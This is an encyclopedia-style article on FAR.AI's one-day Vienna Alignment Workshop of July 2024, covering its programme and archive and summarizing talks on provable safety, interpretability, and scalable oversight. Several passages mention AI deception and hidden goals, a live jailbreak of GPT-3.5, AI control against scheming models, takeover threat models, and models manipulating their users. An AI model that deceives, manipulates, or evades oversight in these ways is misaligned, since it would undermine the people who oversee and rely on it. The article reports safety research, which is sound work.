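# The Vienna Alignment Workshop of July 2024

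## The event, its speakers and its recordings

The Vienna Alignment Workshop was a one-day meeting on how to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. It took place on Sunday, 21 July 2024, just before the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main research conferences, opened in the same city. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, organized the workshop, and 129 people took part. It was the third in FAR.AI's Alignment Workshop series, after San Francisco in February 2023 and New Orleans that December.

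FAR.AI wrote in *What's New at FAR.AI* that it aims its workshops mainly at machine learning researchers, to build up AI safety and governance as a research field. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind recalled on the Vienna panel, transcribed in *Current Issues in AI Safety* (2024), that ten years earlier it took a lot of work just to get safety people and machine learning people to talk to each other. Russell (2024) told the workshop in *AI: What If We Succeed?* that the safety field still had no global conference of its own. It relied on smaller meetings such as FAR.AI's. Philanthropy paid for some of them, including the New Orleans workshop, for which Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $166,500.

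AI alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, including on tasks that people cannot easily check. Much of the Vienna programme concerned large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Developers commonly refine them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they rate highly. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model, to explain its outputs. Evaluations test what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Krakovna worked on evaluations for dangerous capabilities, such as persuasion and hacking. The results can inform a decision on whether to release a model.

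### Format and speakers

*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024), FAR.AI's own recap of the event, reports 11 invited speakers. Seven gave talks and four sat on a panel. A five-person programme committee organised the day: Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin; Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind; Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-founder of the UK AI Safety Institute (the British government's body for testing advanced models); Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative; and Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's founder. Phuong and Trager were also invited speakers, and Gleave moderated the panel.

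Two of the four panellists came from outside computer science. Gillian Hadfield had trained in economics and law and had just moved to Johns Hopkins University, and Trager had been a professor of political science. The other two, Krakovna and David Krueger, were machine learning researchers who had worried about AI risk since they were students. Gleave asked the four which risks they considered central and which areas of research they thought underrated or overrated. Attendees could send questions through the event's app, but time ran out before the panel reached any.

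The talks covered six themes. Besides interpretability and governance, these were:

- guaranteed safe AI, meaning AI designed so that mathematical proof as well as testing can show its safety;
- robustness, or reliable behaviour on unfamiliar and deliberately hostile inputs;
- dangerous capability evaluations; and
- scalable oversight, the use of AI help so that people can judge work too hard for them to judge alone.

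Two series of lightning talks, each a few minutes long, filled out the programme.

| Format | Speaker and affiliation | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) | Guaranteed safe AI |
| Talk | Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind) | Robustness |
| Talk | Neel Nanda (Google DeepMind) | Interpretability |
| Talk | David Bau (Northeastern University) | Interpretability |
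| Talk | Helen Toner (Center for Security and Emerging Technology) | Governance |
| Talk | Mary Phuong (Google DeepMind) | Dangerous capability evaluations |
| Keynote | Jan Leike (Anthropic) | Scalable oversight |
| Panel | Victoria Krakovna (Google DeepMind), David Krueger (University of Cambridge), Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins University), Robert Trager (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) | Current issues in AI safety |
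| Lightning, morning | Aditya Gopalan | RLHF that allows for uncertainty |
| | Oliver Klingefjord | Human values |
| | Vincent Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon University) | Game theory and social choice |
| | Stephen Casper (MIT) | Training and testing models against attacks |
| | Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | Elicitation: getting a model to use all the ability it has |
| Lightning, afternoon | Jelena Luketina and Herbie Bradley (UK AI Safety Institute) | Update on the institute |
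| | Ben Bucknall (Centre for the Governance of AI) | Technical work in support of governance |
| | Zhaowei Zhang | Alignment as a social and technical problem |
| | Alex Tamkin | Human agency |
| | Vikrant Varma | Finding what a language model knows without labelled data |
| | Sophie Bridgers | Scalable oversight in fact-checking |

Tan doesn't list institutions for most of the lightning speakers. Their talks left little time to present evidence. Bucknall (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, ran short of time at a slide of examples and referred the audience to a paper due out the following week.

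About 250 researchers came to an open social after the workshop, roughly twice as many as had attended the workshop itself. On the Monday, nearly 100 people joined an unconference, a meeting whose sessions the attendees run. It had 18 lightning talks and five sessions.

### The archive and its faults

FAR.AI's archive page for the event, *Vienna Alignment Workshop*, lists 18 sessions: the seven talks, the panel and ten lightning talks. It covers only the Sunday. The pages for the panel and the sessions by Russell, Carlini, Leike and Bucknall include transcripts, and Tan directs readers to FAR.AI's website and YouTube channel for the full recordings. The transcripts contain errors. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears as "Nick Boston" in the panel transcript, and the conference NeurIPS seems to have become "Europe's" in Russell's.

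A bigger problem for anyone citing the keynote is that the archive has swapped the titles of two talks by Leike. Tan gives the title of the Vienna keynote as "Supervising AI on Hard Tasks". But in the archive, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) is the talk from the San Francisco workshop, in which Leike names his broad theme as scaling reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Vienna keynote is archived as *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024). In it, Leike begins by saying that he will talk about how to supervise AI on hard tasks, and later recommends a presentation "here at ICML". Searching for the keynote by its correct title therefore leads to a talk given 17 months earlier, before the experiments that Leike described in Vienna.

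The dates are wrong as well. Seventeen of the 18 sessions are dated 20 July, the day before the workshop. In *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, on the same site, nearly every session is dated 9 December 2023, although that meeting opened on the 10th, so the 20 July date is not evidence that some Vienna talks took place a day early. Casper's lightning talk is dated 25 October 2024, which was the second day of the next workshop in the series. Casper spoke there too, and the date may have come from that workshop.

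The archive is missing two items. The first is "an opening talk", which Gleave cites in the panel transcript as the source of three risks. Hadfield repeats these as misuse, misalignment and destabilization. Tan, however, describes the event as opening with the panel. The second is the update from the UK AI Safety Institute, which appears in the recap.

In the recap, Tan counts 12 lightning talks but names 11, which had 12 speakers because Luketina and Bradley shared one. Tan was probably counting speakers, though there may have been a twelfth talk that nobody recorded.

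### The programme compared with the workshops before and after

The Vienna workshop had the smallest programme of the four in FAR.AI's archive for 2023 and 2024, and was the only one to last a single day. *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* reports that 80 researchers attended the first meeting, on 27 and 28 February 2023, which had seven main talks and 19 lightning talks. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024) reports 149 participants in New Orleans, with a keynote, 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (Tan, 2024) reports 160 participants at the meeting in Santa Cruz, California, on 24 and 25 October 2024. A theme covered in one talk therefore took up a larger share of the programme in Vienna than it would have at the other workshops.

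**Guaranteed safe AI.** None of the San Francisco titles concerned proofs of safety. In New Orleans, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, gave the keynote on quantitative safety guarantees, and Max Tegmark spoke on provably safe AI. FAR.AI then held a separate workshop on the subject in Berkeley in April 2024, which, according to *Past Events*, led to a position paper on the principles of "Guaranteed Safe AI". Three months later, the phrase shared a heading with robustness in the Vienna programme, and Russell spoke in support of it. In Santa Cruz in October, the phrase was not in any heading, and the only talks on the subject were two lightning talks: one by Sheila McIlraith on formal languages for writing instructions and norms, and one by Zac Hatfield-Dodds titled "Formal Verification is Overrated".

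**Governance** received more attention at each successive workshop. San Francisco had no main talk on it; the closest was Percy Liang's lightning talk on transparency and standards for evaluating language models. In New Orleans it became one of four research directions, and Gleave (2023), in *AGI Safety*, described it as technical safety standards and work to spread best practice and make sure everyone follows it. Hadfield spoke there on building an "off switch" for AI, and Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, told the same audience that safety was not purely a technical problem. In Vienna, governance was the subject of Toner's talk, much of the panel, and the lightning talks by Bucknall, Zhang and the UK AI Safety Institute. Santa Cruz held a full session on it, with five speakers covering AI security and policy in Washington, Britain, the European Union and China, as well as an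 evening conversation about the failure of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

The workshops covered evaluations from the start. In San Francisco, Ajeya Cotra's main talk was about why a model's awareness of its own situation makes safety hard to measure, and Ethan Perez gave a lightning talk on evaluations written by models. In New Orleans, Owain Evans discussed a form of reasoning that might let future models cheat on tests. Vienna was the first workshop to name evaluations in a heading, alongside governance, and the first with a main talk on tests for dangerous capabilities. Coverage grew again in October, when Beth Barnes of METR, an organization that tests frontier models, spoke in a session on monitoring and assurance, Casper argued for rigorous third-party evaluations, and several lightning talks dealt with testing.

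All four programmes had main talks on interpretability. In San Francisco, Chris Olah presented mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms a network has learned. Been Kim and Roger Grosse spoke in New Orleans, where there were also several shorter contributions on how networks represent and compute things. Two of the seven talks in Vienna were on interpretability, more than on any other theme. Two of the main talks in Santa Cruz, by Atticus Geiger and Andy Zou, were also on interpretability.

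**Oversight.** Leike covered scalable oversight in San Francisco and again in his Vienna keynote. In New Orleans, between those two workshops, Sam Bowman spoke on debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and Collin Burns spoke on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Bridgers also gave a lightning talk on oversight in Vienna, but the theme had no heading there. The heading returned in Santa Cruz, with one talk on debate and another on models that learn to manipulate the users whose feedback trains them. "Generalization" shared a heading with robustness in New Orleans but did not appear in a heading in Vienna, although Leike's keynote covered it.

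**Robustness.** No main talk in San Francisco had robustness in its title. In New Orleans, Zico Kolter bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 live on stage and got it to explain how to hotwire a car. In Vienna, Carlini's talk and Casper's lightning talk covered the topic. The October workshop had three main talks under the robustness heading, including Gleave's on whether larger models alone would solve the problem.

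**Risks and threat models.** Much of the main programme in San Francisco covered the dangers of AI. Ilya Sutskever, then of OpenAI, opened with the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities), and Paul Christiano described how misaligned systems might take over. In New Orleans, Gleave's framing talk divided the risks into misuse and "rogue AI". Destabilization had become a third category by the Vienna workshop, where risks were mainly discussed in the opening talk and the panel. The main talks covered risks again in Santa Cruz, where Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind opened with the risk from flawed reward models, which score another model's answers during training.

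Two topics, AI control and safety cases, were new by name in Santa Cruz. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research presented AI control, a set of techniques for staying safe even if a model is working against its operators. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop* lists safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, among the topics that participants explored.

The series has since grown. *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports over 150 attendees in April 2025, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports more than 300 researchers that December. Both programmes included control and safety cases. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports more than 200 attendees in March 2026. The most recent workshop, held alongside ICML in July 2026, focused on reliable measurements and enforceable standards and drew nearly 200 people, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop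 2026* (2026).

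## The case for systems whose workings are understood

### Russell's argument for provable safety

Stuart Russell began with two premises he expected most of the audience to accept: AI systems will one day exceed human abilities, and people must keep control of them. He concluded that the only acceptable systems are "provably beneficial" ones, backed by formal mathematical guarantees.

Russell called the usual phrase, "making AI safe", a conceptual trap because it implies that an AI system arrives like an alien spaceship and safety researchers must then make whatever is inside harmless. He thought this hopeless and argued that developers should build systems that are safe by construction, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. He also said that a job done properly would need no testing. That goes further than his comparison, since aircraft makers test their designs as well as analysing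 them.

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Russell tried to turn that worry into an answerable question by asking what mathematical problem people could give a machine so that they would be happy with the result, however well the machine solved it.

A fixed objective fails this test. King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for, and an AI system told to prevent climate change might do so by eliminating the people who cause it. A more capable system would make the outcome worse. Imitation, the basis of large language models, fails for another reason. Human behaviour is full of goals, so a system that learns to imitate it is likely to acquire goals too, and to pursue them on its own account. Russell's example was chatbots that try to persuade people to marry them, a normal goal for a human but a useless one for a machine.

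His alternative is the assistance game, a formal model with at least one human player and one machine player. The machine has to act in the person's interests but is explicitly uncertain what those interests are. A machine that solves the game well defers to people and leaves alone any part of the world it is unsure about. It also lets people switch it off. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the machine goes ahead, the expected gain is 2. If it lets the person decide, and the person knows whether the plan is good, they will allow it only if it is, and the expected gain rises to 6. A machine that acts only in the person's interests therefore has a reason to let them switch it off.

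Asking helps only if the machine is unsure of the person's wishes, and it helps less if the person often presses the switch by mistake. The unsolved problems Russell listed included human irrationality, changing preferences (which a machine might satisfy by manipulating people), and games with many people and machines playing at once. He reported progress, including an assistant that works out what a Minecraft player is building and helps with it, but said that none of these systems was yet available to replace ChatGPT.

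Russell proposed formal oracles as a fallback. Such a system only chooses which mathematically valid step to take next in solving a problem or proving a theorem. Since every step is valid, it can only output true consequences of what people put in, and he thought it would be reasonably easy to prove safe. He saw oracles as a third option, still of great economic value, if the only other choices were shutting AI down or "driving off the cliff".

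Russell expected companies to object that nobody can make high-confidence statements about the safety of today's systems. He answered with a story in which aviation had developed by breeding ever larger birds. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because they keep eating passengers or dropping them in the ocean, so the breeders lobby Congress to abolish the regulations. Russell argued that the companies chose a technology about which they can prove very little, and that this is their problem, not the human race's.

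He wanted regulators to set red lines, and developers to prove in advance that their systems would not cross them. For instance, a system must not copy itself without permission, break into other computers, or advise terrorists on biological weapons. He did not ask for proof that a system is "safe", a word too vague and too dependent on culture to define. An unremovable detector and an off switch would serve as backup. Unauthorised copying is an event on a computer that can be defined fairly exactly, but dangerous biological advice is harder to define because it has to be separated from ordinary biology.

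Some developers would ignore any such rule, so Russell wanted the hardware to enforce it. Computers now run almost any software they receive. Under proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s, software comes with a proof of its own properties, and the chip checks that proof before running the software, so no central authority has to issue certificates. If approved software also could not run on chips without the check, users would have a reason to switch to the new hardware quickly.

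Russell ended by calling for three new bodies, and hoped for news of all of them by the end of 2024. The first, an international association with its own global conference, was already under way and became the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with IASEAI, writes that a steering committee under Russell convened in May 2024 and that the association became a nonprofit that November. Its first conference took place on 6 and 7 February 2025 at the OECD's Paris headquarters, with Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. Werner (2026), in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*, announced a second for 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House, also in Paris. The association has more than 2,000 members, according to CDAC Network. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *International Association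 for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) gave details of a recommended grant of $1.95 million.

The other two were a research institute funded on a global scale and companies, comparable in size to today's developers, that would build provably safe AI. It is less clear what became of these two.

### A network that adds by rotation

Russell wanted to replace black boxes with systems built from parts that people understand. Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, works on understanding the existing ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) compared this to recovering a program's source code from its compiled version. Training pushes a network to find algorithms that work, whether or not they are legible.

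His first demonstration was a network that adds modulo 113, which means that totals of 113 or more wrap round, as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind chatbots, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right and almost all the others wrong, as a network does when it has only memorised. After about 10,000 passes through the same data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a late jump known as grokking.

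The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. In the simplest version, the 113 numbers sit evenly around a circle, about 3.186° apart:

1. The number 100 becomes an angle of 318.6°, and 20 becomes 63.7°.
2. Together they make 382.3°. A full turn is 360°, so this is the same position as 22.3°.
3. The number at 22.3° is 7, the right answer.

Adding angles on a circle produces the wrapping automatically. The network represents the angles as sines and cosines, and its middle layers combine them using an identity from school trigonometry, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between that answer's angle and the combined angle. The score is highest, at 1, when the difference is zero.

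On one circle, though, 8 would score 0.998, almost as high as 7's score of 1. The network separates the two scores by using five circles, on which each step turns 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. If all five counted equally, 7 would score 5 and 8 would score about −2.

Nanda gave four lines of evidence for this account, and the paper supplies the numbers:

- Periodic patterns run through the whole network. The table that turns numbers into vectors has only six frequencies of any size, and the later layers make significant use of five of them.
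- Researchers can read steps of the algorithm off the weights. The part that turns neuron activity into scores consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, with an error under 0.55%.
- The algorithm predicts the mathematical form of individual neurons. Most of them closely fit simple products of sines and cosines at a single frequency.
- Removing the five frequencies reduces the network to guessing. Removing the other 95% of frequencies makes it slightly better.

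The last of these is the strongest because it tests what the network uses, not just what an observer can find in it. The analysis also explained the jump in accuracy. The rotation mechanism grew gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and accuracy rose sharply only later, as training removed those answers.

Explaining a small network is still far from explaining a chatbot, and even small networks can differ in how they work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a quite different mechanism for the same addition task. A full explanation of one network may therefore not hold for another.

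In the questions afterwards, Lauro Langosco asked whether Nanda had ever tried to falsify the idea that networks are understandable. Nanda replied that this was very hard, because a failure might only mean that the researchers lacked the skill. Research on networks that multiply numbers modulo 113 later provided an example. Earlier studies had found a dense jumble of frequencies and taken multiplication to be less interpretable than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the use of the wrong mathematical tool. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of one fixed number, modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Analysed in terms of these exponents, the network's algorithm is simple, because it turns multiplication into addition.

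### Sparse autoencoders

Nanda did this work because AI systems might deceive people. A trustworthy system and one that is biding its time may behave identically, and looking inside is one of the few ways to tell them apart. Leike's keynote suggested that better elicitation would also help. To look inside such systems, researchers need to find units of meaning in models far larger than the adding network.

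Single neurons turned out not to be those units. Nanda mentioned one that responds to poetry, card games and poker. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving each concept a direction nearly at right angles to the others. The concepts then interfere a little, which matters less if only a few are active at a time. On this account, the activity for "king" is roughly the "male" direction plus the "royalty" direction.

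A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. It takes in a list of activations, x, from the model under study, converts it to a much longer list of scores, f, and uses the scores to rebuild the original as a weighted sum of directions. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …),

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises activity in the scores, so that most of them stay at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find. The hope is that the sparsest description will also be one that people can understand.

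By July 2024 developers had applied the method to GPT-4 and to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded both to insecure code and to pictures of browser security warnings. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude said its physical form was the bridge. Changing the feature changed the output, so the link was more than a correlation. Sam Marks, working in David Bau's lab, had used the features of a small model to repair a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender.

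Nanda said that the idea behind the autoencoders, that activations are sparse sums of meaningful directions, had fair support but no proof. He was optimistic about the autoencoders themselves but considered them unproven too, and he wanted to see whether they helped with practical problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

### Guarantees and partial evidence

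Nanda also said he was "pretty skeptical" of attempts to use interpretability to get guarantees as strong as those of formal verification. He saw it as a source of additional evidence, and added that opinions in the field differed. Adam Gleave asked whether people could reason about a frontier model even if they had a complete explanation of it. Nanda expected the broad outlines to make sense, with a huge number of rules of thumb underneath. He guessed that deception would not be concealed among those rules, because something as important as pursuing a goal ought to have its own machinery, but said that nobody had tested this.

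Russell could accept all of this, since his case for changing the technology rests on the difficulty of proving anything about the present one, but he and Nanda disagree about what to do next. Nanda thought it politically unrealistic to expect that nobody would release artificial general intelligence, and wanted better tools for the systems companies are building. Russell's approach offers much stronger assurance, but only if someone can make it work on problems as varied as those that language models handle, which he conceded was still some way off.

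By 2025 Nanda had become more pessimistic about fully understanding neural networks. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI risk, that the ambitious version of interpretability had not worked out and that he saw no realistic way for it to provide robust guarantees. He didn't think any other method could provide them either. He had previously seen a small chance that interpretability would matter enormously, but now saw a high chance that it would matter a fair amount.

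Part of the reason was an experiment by his own team, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025. They tested whether sparse autoencoders helped to spot harmful requests to Google's Gemma 2 model, including requests disguised by a jailbreak. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the activations goes with harmful requests. The team trained both methods on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to lower the priority of research on sparse autoencoders.

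Marks, by then at Anthropic, objected that the test was unfair. Even a perfect breakdown of a model's activity might not help a classifier cope with new data, he argued, so the result was weak evidence about how good the breakdown was. Nanda answered that the experiment was only one of several reasons for his change of mind, and that a gap this large still counted against the method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, added to the evidence by finding that simple methods could match several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders.

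The sparsity penalty causes one known fault. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with E" and another for "elephant". The second implies the first, so the autoencoder can lower its penalty by leaving the first feature off whenever the word is "elephant". The first feature then means "starts with E, except for elephant", which is no longer a sensible concept. Someone who relied on a feature with this kind of gap to detect deception could miss cases.

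The method has done better when researchers don't know what they are looking for. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers secretly trained a goal into a model and had teams try to find it. A team with sparse autoencoders finished first, though Marks later noted that ordinary semantic search of the training data was a good substitute for them even there.

Results from 2026 have not revived the larger hopes for sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were all known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from a real model's activity, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check against. Interpretability as a whole has fared better than this one method. Nanda now recommends probes, which take little compute, as monitors,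 and researchers can still explain small networks completely, as the multiplication result shows. These methods are still far from providing the proof that Russell wants.

### Finding what a model knows without labels

A drawback of probes is that they need labelled examples. People can label a request as harmful fairly easily, but it is much harder to label cases in which a model knows something and gives a different answer. Vikrant Varma pointed out that labels are missing for exactly the cases where the risk is highest.

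Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way round this, called contrast-consistent search. The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, adds "yes" to one copy and "no" to another, and records the model's internal activity for both. If one answer is true, the other must be false. The method looks for a direction in the activity that fits this rule across many questions, on the assumption that the direction will track what the model represents as true.

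Varma (2024) explained why the assumption fails in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. He and his colleagues added the opinion of an invented character, Alice, to a set of film reviews. Her opinion was unrelated to whether the review was positive, but the method picked it up much more strongly than the review's sentiment. Another test asked whether a text was about a company or some other topic, and Alice was an anti-capitalist who always gave the wrong answer for texts about companies. About half of the probes learned Alice's answers instead of the true ones.

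The consistency rule is flawed because Alice's opinion satisfies it as well as the truth does. "Alice would say yes" and "Alice would say no" also exclude each other. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Discussion*, concluded that the method finds whichever feature is most prominent. They put the chance that it would not directly help alignment at over 95%, and the chance that the wider family of consistency-based methods would not at 70%. In a safety test, the worry is that a probe might learn what the user believes, and so pass a flattering answer as readily as an honest one. Varma suggested that mechanistic interpretability might find some structural difference between truth and the other features that satisfy the rule.

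### Understanding, control and power

David Bau changed the subject of his talk on the way to Vienna. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and Bau was stranded in Zurich, in a hotel whose management system had failed. In *Resilience and Interpretability* (Bau, 2024), he used the experience to answer an earlier speaker's doubt about the purpose of interpretability. That speaker was probably Krueger, who had remarked on the field's popularity.

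Bau distinguished resilience from the more familiar aims of reliability and robustness. Benchmarks measure reliability, which is performance in the expected case, and deliberate attacks on a system test its robustness. Resilience is the ability of the people and institutions around a system to cope with events nobody foresaw.

The hotel staff coped well in some respects, allocating rooms on paper, opening doors with a master key and taking payments through a separate card system. They knew what the failed software had been doing, they had the means to do it themselves, and their employer trusted them to make decisions, such as whether to believe a guest who claimed to have paid. But the lights came on every hour all night and the heating went off, and the front desk did not understand why, could not control the system and was not allowed to cut the power.

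Bau wanted people to have the same understanding, control and power over AI. To gain understanding, his lab had traced how a language model gets from the words "Miles Davis" to facts about the musician, such as that he played the trumpet. Once researchers have found where this happens, they can edit the fact by changing the weights directly, which gives them control. Bau's group had made similar edits to an image generator that drew doctors as near-identical men, and it then drew a more varied group.

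Such edits may suppress a fact without deleting it. In the 2025 interview, Nanda discussed a possible example from earlier work by Bau's group, which got a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model edited in this way can answer "Rome" when someone mentions the tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born. The difference between suppression and deletion hardly matters for a harmless fact, but it matters a great deal if a developer believes it has removed dangerous knowledge from a model, because a suppressed fact is easier to bring back than a deleted one.

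Bau argued that power is mostly a question of access. Training a large model costs about $100 million in electricity and adapting it costs about $1,000, but the same companies do both and keep the models closed. Releasing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because even a small experiment on Meta's Llama 3 405B, due out that week, would need about $2 million of hardware. Bau's answer was the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared service on which scientists can inspect and alter a large model's internal activity without owning the machines. He was recruiting its first users at ICML. The Bau Lab's *Creating Resilience in AI* has since made the same case for investment in understanding, control and power, alongside recommendations for the White House's AI Action Plan.

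## The case for supervising and testing what a system does

Bau and Nanda wanted to know how a system arrives at its answers. Jan Leike's keynote was about how people can tell whether those answers are good when the work is too hard for them to judge. Leike had recently moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and the three experiments he described came from his former team.

### Judging without an answer key

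Leike reduced the problem to yes-or-no questions for which nobody has the true labels, such as whether one answer is better than another, whether a statement is true, or whether someone was harmed during an AI agent's long series of actions. For now, developers can pay people to answer most such questions and train models on the results, but that will stop working when people can no longer tell which answers are right.

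Leike saw two approaches to tasks that people struggle to judge. In scalable oversight, AI assistants help people evaluate the work. This approach assumes that work is easier to evaluate than to produce, and that the same is true of the assistants' help. People can check an assistant's criticism more easily than they could have written it, and a second assistant can help them check the first. In the other approach, generalization, developers train a model on tasks that people can judge well and rely on it to apply what it has learned to the harder ones without supervision. In the extreme version, which Leike called "RLHF YOLO", they collect some human preferences and hope for the best. He had doubts about this too, but wanted to see the experiment.

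Without true labels, it is also hard to know whether either route is working. Researchers can sometimes run a program and see what happens, or pay experts to check what ordinary raters decided. But nobody wants to find out whether an agent harms people by letting it try, and at some point there will be no better experts to hire. Leike preferred two other measures:

- **Deliberately flawed answers.** Someone takes an answer and puts a mistake in it. Nobody needs to know how good the original was, because the altered version is very likely worse, and a good judge should notice.
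- **Adversarial evaluations.** Researchers train a model to add the flaws, making them as subtle and severe as it can, or to get round the oversight in some other way.

The planted flaws should resemble the ones that models produce naturally, which Leike said was difficult to achieve.

He also admitted that some of these questions may have no single correct answer. In his lightning talk, Oliver Klingefjord took up that problem by asking which values developers should train a model towards. A fixed set of labels would miss how values depend on context and change over time, but according to Tan, Klingefjord's framework allows for both.

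### Weak supervisors and strong students

The first experiment tested generalization. Nobody can yet study people supervising a model much smarter than they are, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the person's place:

1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels.
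3. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the student had recovered:

(student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the larger model's ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%. If it had copied its supervisor, mistakes included, it would have recovered none.

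The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest supervisor, the strongest student recovered only about 25%. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost nothing when the supervisor was very small.

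Leike said he cared about reward modelling, the step in RLHF in which a model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and not much about the language tasks. On this task the students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, helped somewhat. Recovery reached 30 to 40% only when the researchers also used the true labels to decide when to stop training, and nobody would have those labels in the case that matters.

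Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale. If people one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, as the small model supervised the large one, their feedback may leave much of a system's ability unused. He stressed that this was an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models. Burns and colleagues identified two reasons their set-up may make the problem look easier than it is. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and therefore at copying their mistakes. The models in the experiment had also seen plenty of human-level work on similar tasks, whereas nobody can supply examples of superhuman work.

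A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. It recommends using a more accurate supervisor and stopping training before the student learns the supervisor's errors. On this account, the two routes complement each other, because scalable oversight is an attempt to improve the supervisor.

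Reward models can also misjudge ordinary answers. Tan reports that Aditya Gopalan, in a lightning talk on making RLHF account for uncertainty, called for resolving inconsistencies in reward models. If two reward models score the same answer very differently, at least one is wrong, and a system trained to maximise the wrong score will learn the error.

### Critics that look for bugs

In the second experiment, Leike's team pushed one of the simplest forms of scalable oversight as far as they could. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to point out flaws in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors added subtle bugs to the code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used the rankings to train the critic by RLHF.

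The critic caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. The team estimated that a larger model without this training would need about 30 times as much computing power to do as well. Leike pointed out, however, that the test bugs came from the same process as the training bugs, so the critic was likely to do well on them. Better evidence comes from naturally occurring bugs, on which raters preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

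The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who had no critique marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers as severely. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first seems to cover only answers the critic flagged, but they suggest that raters were missing real errors.

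The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it made fewer false reports than the critic did alone, and caught a similar number of real bugs.

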